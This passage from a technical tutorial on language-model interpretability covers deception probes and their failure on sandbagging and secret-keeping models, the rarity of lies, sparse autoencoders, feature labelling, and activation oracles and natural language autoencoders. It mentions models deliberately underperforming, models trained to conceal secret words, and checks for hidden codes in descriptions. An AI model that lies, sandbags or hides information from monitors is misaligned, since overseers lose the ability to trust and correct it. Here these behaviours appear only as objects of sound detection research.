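The first two rows are Apollo's probes and the third is Cooney and colleagues'. The score of 0.170 means the probe usually rated the correct answer as less truthful, apparently because that answer broke the formatting instruction. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Its training data included cases where obeying the prompt meant saying something false, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence because the characters were new to the probe. Even so, this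 probe detects statements that contradict what the normal assistant would say, including harmless acting as well as lies.

A probe can fail on a new kind of data even when the model's activations contain the information it was trained to detect. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. The direction it had learned from role-play did not carry over, and its AUROC was only 0.606, but a probe trained on sandbagging examples at the same layer reached 0.869.

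More varied training data can help, but its effect is easy to overestimate. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma model fell to an average score of 0.485 when the model wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as a pirate's. With four styles added to the training data, a probe scored 0.983 on four others, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the failure. However, the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921, so the change of layer may account for most of the improvement.

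The hardest test so far used models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, close to guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked replies better than chance, but its threshold was poorly placed for them. The probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender behaviour, so training the models to lie cannot fully explain the drop.

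*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence of wider transfer. It reports that a probe built on Qwen also detected deception in two other model families, although this result weakened after a check for differences in prompt length. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers lack confidently labeled examples of strategic deception. Without these examples, nobody can measure how well a probe detects such deception.

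### When lies are rare

Test sets often contain about as many lies as honest replies, but real traffic probably doesn't. Suppose 10,000 messages contain 10 lies, and a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alerts that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The probe's balanced accuracy is 97%, but about ten of every eleven alerts are false. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were lies, 91% of the probe's alerts would be correct.

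When lies are this rare, false alarms matter more than missed lies. Catching every lie would barely change the 9%, but reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half. Confirming such a low rate takes many honest examples, since 1,000 would produce only one false alarm on average. The examples also have to resemble the messages the probe will monitor, because a threshold set on ordinary requests may flag far more than 1% of fictional dialogue.

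The probe can still be useful as a filter. The 109 or so flagged messages will include nine or ten lies, while a random sample of the same size will usually include none. But most flagged messages are not lies, so a single alert doesn't prove that the model lied.

### Information the model may not use

If a probe passes these tests, a classifier of its kind can extract the information from that layer, but the model may not use that information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes in a setting where the correct effect of each intervention was known. The ordinary least-squares probe had by far the lowest prediction error, but moving activations along its direction had no effect on the output. A probe with a penalty on large weights had more than ten times the prediction error, yet interventions along its direction mostly had the correct effect.

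*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried several directions for controlling which instruction Llama-3.1-8B followed when instructions conflicted. The direction that best separated the cases raised the measure of control only from 0.132 to 0.156, and made the model refuse and repeat itself. An average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each type of conflict, raised the measure to 0.530.

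## Browsing and labelling learned features

A probe can only find a property that someone has already named and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions, called features, from a model's activations without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. People or language models then look at what each feature responds to and name it.

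### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions to produce a reconstruction, x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets weak values to zero. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, each feature learns its own threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged. The basic training objective is to minimise

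loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. For their release, McDougall and colleagues replaced the second term with one that pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target. Other SAEs penalise the total strength of the features or keep only a fixed number of the strongest.

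The three overlapping directions from the superposition example show the trade-off. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87) and λ = 0.1, and suppose the activation is (1.9, 0.2). Using A alone at strength 1.9 gives (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty for one active feature is 0.1, so the loss is 0.14. Raising A to 2.015 and adding B at strength 0.23 removes the error, but the penalty for two active features brings the loss to 0.2. Training therefore favours the single feature with a small error. It also favours giving a common concept its own direction, because one active feature can then replace several.

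A real SAE is much larger. One from the first Gemma Scope release, for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, rewrites vectors of 2,304 numbers using 16,384 features. Its encoder and decoder matrices each hold 2,304 × 16,384 numbers, which makes about 75 million in total for this one layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 38 of the features, or 0.2%, are active on an average token.

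### Ready-made dictionaries

Few beginners need to train an SAE, since several groups have released sets of them, often called dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer of the Gemma 3 models. It also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation. Most layers offer a choice of about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and four layers per model offer more sizes, up to a million features. For finding features linked to a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs from those four layers, with 262,000 features and 30 to 60 active at a time.

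Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Six of the seven are base models, so someone studying a Qwen chat model may be using features fitted to different weights. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this with SAEs trained on a public dataset for three Qwen3 chat models. Gemma Scope 2 covers both base and chat models.

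SAELens is a free Python library for training and using SAEs, developed by David Chanin at the organisation that runs Neuronpedia. Chanin and colleagues report that it can also train small SAEs on synthetic data. This is a good exercise for a beginner, who can check the learned features against the known correct ones.

### A feature page

Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page. The page for feature 130263, from layer 11 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, has two machine-written labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature "lens", while o4-mini described it as responding to technical camera terms, most strongly "lens" but also related words such as "aperture" and "focal".

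To label a feature, a program typically collects the texts that activate it most strongly and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. A feature page normally shows these texts too, so the reader can judge the label against them.

The page also lists the tokens the feature promotes. The list comes from applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, so it has the same weakness at early layers. For feature 130263, the top four entries are forms of "lens" and "lenses", with scores from 0.12 down to 0.09. Next come "Sense", "lush" and a fragment of program code at 0.07. These seem unrelated to lenses, as do the most suppressed tokens, such as "Hot" and "joy", at −0.06, so scores of that size are probably noise. The list describes what a feature adds to the output, which may differ from what activates it. For example, a feature that fires on "camera" could promote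 "lens" as a likely next word.

Density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, here 0.004%, or one token in 25,000. Neuronpedia's page for a denser feature, from the small model Pythia-70M, gives a density of 0.065% and a sample of 32,768 prompts with 128 tokens each. That is 4.2 million tokens and about 2,700 activations, so someone who reads only the top 20 activations has seen less than 1% of them. This feature's label combines the word "catalogue" with variations of "detach". Either the feature has two meanings or the labelling model missed what the examples share.

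Users can also type new text into Neuronpedia and see how strongly a feature activates on each token. Neuronpedia added this live test because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading.

### Testing a label

A label is useful if it predicts where the feature will fire. The two labels for the Llama feature make different predictions, which a reader can write down before running the live test:

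| Test sentence | If the label is "lens" | If it is camera terms |
|---|---|---|
| She wiped the camera lens | Fires | Fires |
| The optician ordered a new contact lens | Fires | Weak or silent |
| He reads history through the lens of class | Fires | Silent |
| He widened the aperture by one stop | Silent | Fires |
| He widened the doorway by one inch | Silent | Silent |

The first sentence fits both labels, so it doesn't help us choose between them, but the next three do. The last sentence is almost identical to the one before it except for the camera term. If the feature also activates on it, neither label is right.

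Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, used near-miss sentences to question Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Gemma 2 2B, which was positive affirmations and encouragement. The feature scored 99.5 on "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese", 77.0 when they made the subject male, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games. They concluded that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement alone. However, changing the person's sex lowered the score by 22.5, and changing the interests lowered it by another 36. They did not test a sentence about a woman who loves cars and football. An encouraging sentence with no person in it would be a fairer test of the original label.

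A label can be too broad even when it describes every example on the page. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examines a Gemma 2 9B feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. The feature identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. In a test of the phrase in English and 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Another feature was wrongly labelled as the names of researchers and scientific authors, when it picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989.

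Labelling a feature also requires reading its weaker activations. For example, a feature might fire on 1,000 tokens in a sample, of which the top 20 are all about camera lenses but only 400 relate to cameras at all. Someone who read only the top 20 would give the feature a camera label that doesn't fit the other 600 tokens. A simple way to catch this is to divide the activations into five bands by strength and read ten random texts from each.

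A feature's label can also depend on the texts used to choose it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from a different collection of text suggested another one. A label based on web pages should therefore also be tested on the kind of text the reader plans to study, such as fiction, program code or chat.

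At each token, the model has processed only the text up to that point. Liu and Han show this with the phrase "then a bank of earth holding the river in place", which follows a mention of a bank with counters and vaults. Directions labelled as financial are active at "bank" because the model has not yet processed "of earth", though a reader who knows how the sentence ends might call this an error.

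### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

Features do not correspond neatly to concepts, even when their labels pass these tests. One reason is splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a feature into narrower ones. A dictionary of 16,000 features might have one for lenses, while one of 262,000 has separate features for camera lenses, contact lenses and telescope lenses. Neither version is the correct one, so the number of features in a dictionary does not measure how many concepts the model has.

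Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents any animal with (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A text about a cat gives (1, 0) and one about a dog gives (1, 1). An SAE could represent the dog with two features, "animal" and "dog", and incur a sparsity penalty for both. But if its "dog" feature points along (1, 1), that feature alone reconstructs the activation with half the penalty. The encoder then computes the strength of "animal" as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs.

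The result is an "animal" feature that never fires on dogs. Its top texts are all about animals, so the label looks right, and the cases it misses do not appear on the page. Running a list of 50 animals through the live test would reveal the gap. Gemma Scope 2 was trained with Matryoshka training, a method meant to reduce absorption, in which smaller subsets of the features must also reconstruct the activation by themselves. This makes a general "animal" feature more likely to fire on dogs too.

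The dictionary also leaves out some of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 22.6% of the variance unexplained. A version with twice as many active features (76) still left 18.6% unexplained. A concept in the unexplained part has no page, so an empty search result does not show that the model lacks the concept.

To check whether the reconstruction error matters for a particular answer, a researcher can replace the activation with its reconstruction. If "Mary" normally leads "John" by 3.5 logits but by only 2.0 after the replacement, the features cannot account for the whole preference, however well they are labelled.

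### Random models and random directions

Researchers often score labels automatically. One method gives a language model a label and some texts with marked tokens, and asks whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested what a high score means by scoring labels for features from untrained models.

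One study trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. It then scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Labels for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model scored about the same, but in the smallest model the randomised versions scored worse. Labels from a control in which each token received fresh random noise every time it appeared scored close to chance.

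The control suggests why random models do so well. A random layer scrambles the vector for "lens" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for the word. The feature's label is accurate even though the model has learned nothing about lenses. However, Heap and colleagues found that features at later layers fire on a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they stay tied to one or a few. A feature that fires on "lens", "aperture" and "focal length" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires on a single word.

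In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions, or the patterns that activate them, were fixed at random or kept near a random starting point. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
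| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of machine-written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are less random than they sound. In the version that matched ordinary SAEs on label accuracy, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE could therefore learn a lot. Even so, the comparison shows that scores on these four tests barely drop when the directions are substantially wrong.

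A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic activations, made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, which is worrying for anyone looking for rare behaviour. The synthetic data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with mostly wrong features.

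### Known concepts and unknown ones

If features capture the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when training data is scarce or flawed. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They compared probes on SAE features with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They tested ordinary conditions as well as small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

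To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they first used validation data to choose the best standard method for each task, then chose again with SAE probes included. In ordinary conditions, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks the second time, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average in the harder conditions either. The probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the tasks.

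An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by letting the SAE probe use every token while the standard probes used only the last one, which raised the SAE probe's share of wins to 19.6%. When they also gave the standard probes a good way to use every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks. The team has since given basic SAE research lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use.

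Defenders of SAEs can reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so it cannot be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of, while a dictionary contains thousands of candidates to browse. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, noting that an SAE splits a difference between two sets of texts into many features, where a classifier gives only one direction, and that sites such as Neuronpedia already have labels for the features.

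Their own work includes two such discoveries. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset marked as correct. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from the dataset's labels in 25% of cases.

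In both cases, the researchers later used logistic regression to find the same problem, so the SAE was not strictly necessary. But the SAE led them to look, which is the benefit its defenders claim. Two examples cannot show how often browsing produces real discoveries rather than false leads. For now, the evidence supports using an SAE to suggest what researchers should look for and a probe to detect it once they know what it is.

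### Neurons and ICA as cheaper alternatives

SAEs take a lot of computing power to train, which is a reason to consider simpler methods. According to Liu and Han, the first Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A new model may also go months without an SAE dictionary.

Using an MLP's neurons as features requires no further training and leaves no reconstruction error, because together the neurons produce the MLP's entire output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so an explanation built from neurons need not be longer than one built from those features. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations contributed by its community.

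Labelling neurons is still difficult because many have several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a group of language-model agents to sort the texts that activate each neuron into clusters and label each cluster separately. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in a Gemma and a Qwen model. After several rounds of revision, the activations predicted from the labels correlated with the real ones at 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer. A single short label for a neuron is therefore likely to be incomplete.

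Liu and Han's method, ICA Lens, applies an older statistical technique, independent component analysis. It is based on the idea that readings along a meaningful direction are usually close to zero and occasionally large, while readings along a random direction tend to follow a bell curve. A standard measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for readings that are 10 on one token in 100 and 0 on the others. The program scales all activations to the same length, removes the correlations between their numbers, and then rotates the axes to make the readings as unlike a bell curve as possible.

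*ICA Lens* finds directions, called components, in a model's activations. One fit per layer on a million activations is enough. The website has a browser for the results and a tutorial for fitting a new model. Each component has a positive and a negative side, which may need different labels. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative side of one component responds to the word "after". The component scores −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaces "after".

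Liu and Han labelled 150 random components from three models and were highly confident of 127 labels. A second expert tested those 127 with new sentences, fully supported 121 and rejected none. The expert saw each label before writing the sentences, which probably made the test more lenient than if the labels had been hidden. ICA did about as well as public SAEs in a test of detecting concepts from a few directions.

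The main limitation of ICA is that it cannot find more components than there are dimensions. GPT-2 small has at most 768 per layer, so if a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, ICA must miss some or combine them. For most components, even the closest SAE feature is only moderately similar. Where the two methods find nearly the same direction, a reader can compare two independently written labels, as Liu and Han did with the supposed encouragement feature. Agreement between the methods makes it less likely that the direction is a quirk of one of them, but both could still find a direction for a single word in a random model.

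## Having a second model describe activations in words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that writes a sentence or a paragraph about a single activation, whereas a feature label describes one direction across many texts in a few words. Given the activation at the end of "The capital of Australia is", the verbaliser might write that the text is a geography quiz and that the next word names an Australian city. Such a description is easier to read than a list of tokens or features but harder to check, because a language model can write a plausible description from very little information.

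### Patchscopes

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), needs no training. It uses activation patching to get a description of an activation in words. The user runs a first prompt and saves the residual stream at one token. The user then writes a second prompt that requests a description of a placeholder, such as "Tell me about X". While the model processes this prompt, a hook replaces the activation at X with the saved one, and the model then writes its answer. As with any patch at a fixed position, the hook should act only on the first forward pass.

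If the saved activation comes from the end of "the animal that spins webs" and the answer is about spiders, the activation probably contained the concept of a spider. But the model never learned to read a middle-layer activation in this way, and the results are often poor. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several verbalisers on questions about short texts, giving each one only the activation at the text's last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03 and activation oracles, which are trained for this task, scored 0.42.

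### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues proposed the design in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wider mix of tasks in *Activation Oracles*. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its training set has about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with the desired output. The oracle is trained to answer questions about a system prompt it cannot see, to do classification tasks, and to give the words near the saved activation.

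Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, give the formula for inserting an activation. If r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and h is the saved one, the oracle continues with

r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. For example, if r = (3, 4), its length is 5. If h = (0, 80), its direction is (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An h of (0, 8) would give the same result, because only the direction of the saved activation reaches the oracle.

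A common test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle receives activations from such a model and has to name the word. With 20 possible words, the baseline accuracy is at most 1 in 20, because without activations the oracle's input would be the same for every word.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover this kind of information without being trained on activations from fine-tuned models. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) had less success with more realistic tasks. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they report that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and invented details when pressed to be specific. Their forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, classifies 49.4% of the responses as generic.

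They also describe a problem they call text inversion. An oracle is trained largely to predict nearby words, so it can work out roughly what the text said and answer from that. An answer such as "the model is unsure about the dosage" may then be a guess based on a passage about medicine, unrelated to how certain the model was.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such a list, because they test a description by checking whether a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic published the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026).

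An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h, scaled to length 1, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a vector, AR(z). The verbaliser's basic reward is

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Suppose the activation h is (0.8, 0.6) and the verbaliser writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor turns "a question about spiders" into (0.6, 0.8), for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It turns "a sentence about animals" into (0, 1), for a squared error of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the first description. It also adjusts the reconstructor to produce vectors closer to (0.8, 0.6) from both descriptions, whether or not the descriptions are true.

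The usual score for the whole system is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reward doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, which they prompt to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style.

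Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 data-centre graphics cards and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Most users will want a ready-made NLA, so Anthropic's release is useful: it includes the code and trained versions for several open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neuronpedia hosts a demo. Each description can run to about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to generate one for every token of a long conversation.

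### Right about the topic, wrong in the details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a description of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The description correctly suggests that the next line will end in "rabbit", but it also wrongly states that the text contains the words "Wearing my white jacket".

Such inventions, or confabulations, are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

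False sentences can survive because they can still help the reconstructor. If the verbaliser writes "King Jungjong" whenever a text is about Korean royal history, the reconstructor can learn to translate that name into the direction for Korean history, which lowers the error even when the text is about a different king. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

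An NLA could also get a good reconstruction score by quoting the end of the original text, without describing anything the model had computed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

Identifying an activation from its description is another weak test of the description's accuracy. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, describes such a test in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into a vector, and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the right activation 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the two halves of the system work together.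 If the activations come from texts on many subjects, a description can identify the right one just by getting the subject and the last few words right.

He also compared descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no classification tasks. He recommends the probe when the question is known in advance, because describing an activation in 128 tokens of text loses much of its information. The vectors rebuilt from the text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals.

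In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor from one released natural language autoencoder (NLA) to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. It chose the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but over a copy with one false claim added only 60.2% of the time. The second result came from 35 pairs and had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The test also treated the NLA's original description as true, although it may already have contained errors. Even so, if the reconstructor barely responds to one added falsehood, its score can't show whether an individual sentence is true.

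The evidence so far suggests that the two networks do not develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden meanings. Denamganaï found that rewording a description reduced accuracy only slightly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small drops after paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The false details are apparently ordinary mistakes that training fails to discourage.

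### What the text already contains

Even an accurate description may be of little use if someone could have written it from the prompt alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a language model the original text and the question but no activations. On some tasks that researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers, activations did not seem to add anything to what this model could work out from the text.

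Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser reads the target model's internal state. Information counts as privileged only if it comes from the target model and cannot be recovered from its input. The same problem affects some NLA evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, and they use these tests mainly to compare NLAs with each other.

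In a November 2026 study of Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing tried to design tests that could not be solved from the text alone. In one, Qwen had to identify the age group of a blog's author, when a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the NLA revealed information that Qwen had represented but could not readily report.

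However, that information was still in the text. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same passages without any activations and was much more accurate than Qwen. Asking a stronger model, if one is available, may be a better way to learn about the author. The NLA result is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Qwen itself had picked up.

The researchers also tested whether NLA descriptions could show why Qwen had answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In the first 30 questions of a prompt, a black square marked the correct option; in the last question, it marked a wrong one. To determine whether the mark had caused an error, the researchers removed it and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. They then tried to use the descriptions to separate 438 errors that the mark had caused from 438 that it had not. Performance improved early in training, but more training and the researchers'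 changes to the method had no effect.

One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing point to another 2026 study, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the answer. Editing the prompt and running the model again is a simpler way to find out.

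### How far to trust an answer

Verbalisers are sometimes wrong, so it would help to know which answers deserve more trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 80% confidence are right half the time, the gap is 0.30. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

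| Measure of confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 possible words | 64.6% | 0.078 | 0.940 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 41.4% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41.4% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 41.4% | 0.582 | 0.516 |

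The oracle's stated confidence was useless. In one example, an oracle for a larger Qwen model reported 100% confidence in both the correct word, "blue", and a wrong answer. Repeated sampling distinguished the two, with 75% agreement on the correct answer and 10% on the wrong one. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20.

Scoring a list of candidates worked best for all four oracles. In free text, nearly all the wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which were not among the 20 possible words. Excluding these generic words often revealed that the oracle had some information about the right word. But someone looking for an unknown problem has no list of candidates and must rely on agreement or token probabilities. Agreement is also less well calibrated on other oracles, with an error of up to 0.18 at the same sampling setting.

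An oracle's failure to give the right answer is hard to interpret, because it may depend on which layer the activations came from. The larger Qwen oracle output the secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% from halfway. A user who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret word.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's activations can also make it worse at reading that model. They had expected the opposite when they trained oracles on activations from Qwen3-8B models with different secret words. Among models that freely gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a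 model with the same secret.

Classifiers could still detect the missing word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answers. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word's direction because it was present in every training example, whatever the question. For models trained to refuse to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. It therefore makes sense to try an oracle trained on the original model before training a new one on the suspect model.

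### Proposed improvements

Several groups have changed the training to try to make the descriptions less vague and reduce invented details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) trains oracles on text that the target model wrote and uses questions that cannot be answered from nearby words alone. The gains in accuracy and specificity were modest but statistically significant.

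Bazzani and Mossing tested four changes to NLAs and combined three of them. The combined version received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations at earlier tokens, and its training ended with a short phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. It did better on most of their tests, and its claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the NLA's descriptions became vague. The fourth change was to train an NLA partly on activations averaged over 4 to 256 tokens, so that fewer descriptions could cover a long transcript. When given averages over many tokens, this NLA found secret words more often than one without the extra training. They trained each version three times on a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the results may not hold for larger models.

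They also found that all their scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but after that the NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how Qwen had solved maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is further evidence that a rising FVE is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are useful.

Zhao and colleagues use one model to reconstruct the original text from the activation and a separate model to answer questions using only that reconstruction. A user can then see whether an error was already in the reconstruction. After four rounds of training, this method scored 0.61 on the Llama test, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. But the same model that supplied the training rewards also graded the results, and 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is also designed to recover the input text, which the user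 normally already has.

Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from closely matched false ones, which would more directly address the failure he measured. He has not yet tested this.

### A procedure for using descriptions

For now, a description is best treated as a source of hypotheses. A user can check one as follows:

1. Try the verbaliser on a case with a known answer, using the layer it was trained on.
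2. Sample 10 to 20 descriptions of the activation, and a few more at each of the neighbouring tokens.
3. Break the descriptions into separate claims, count how often each appears, and discard those that the text contradicts.
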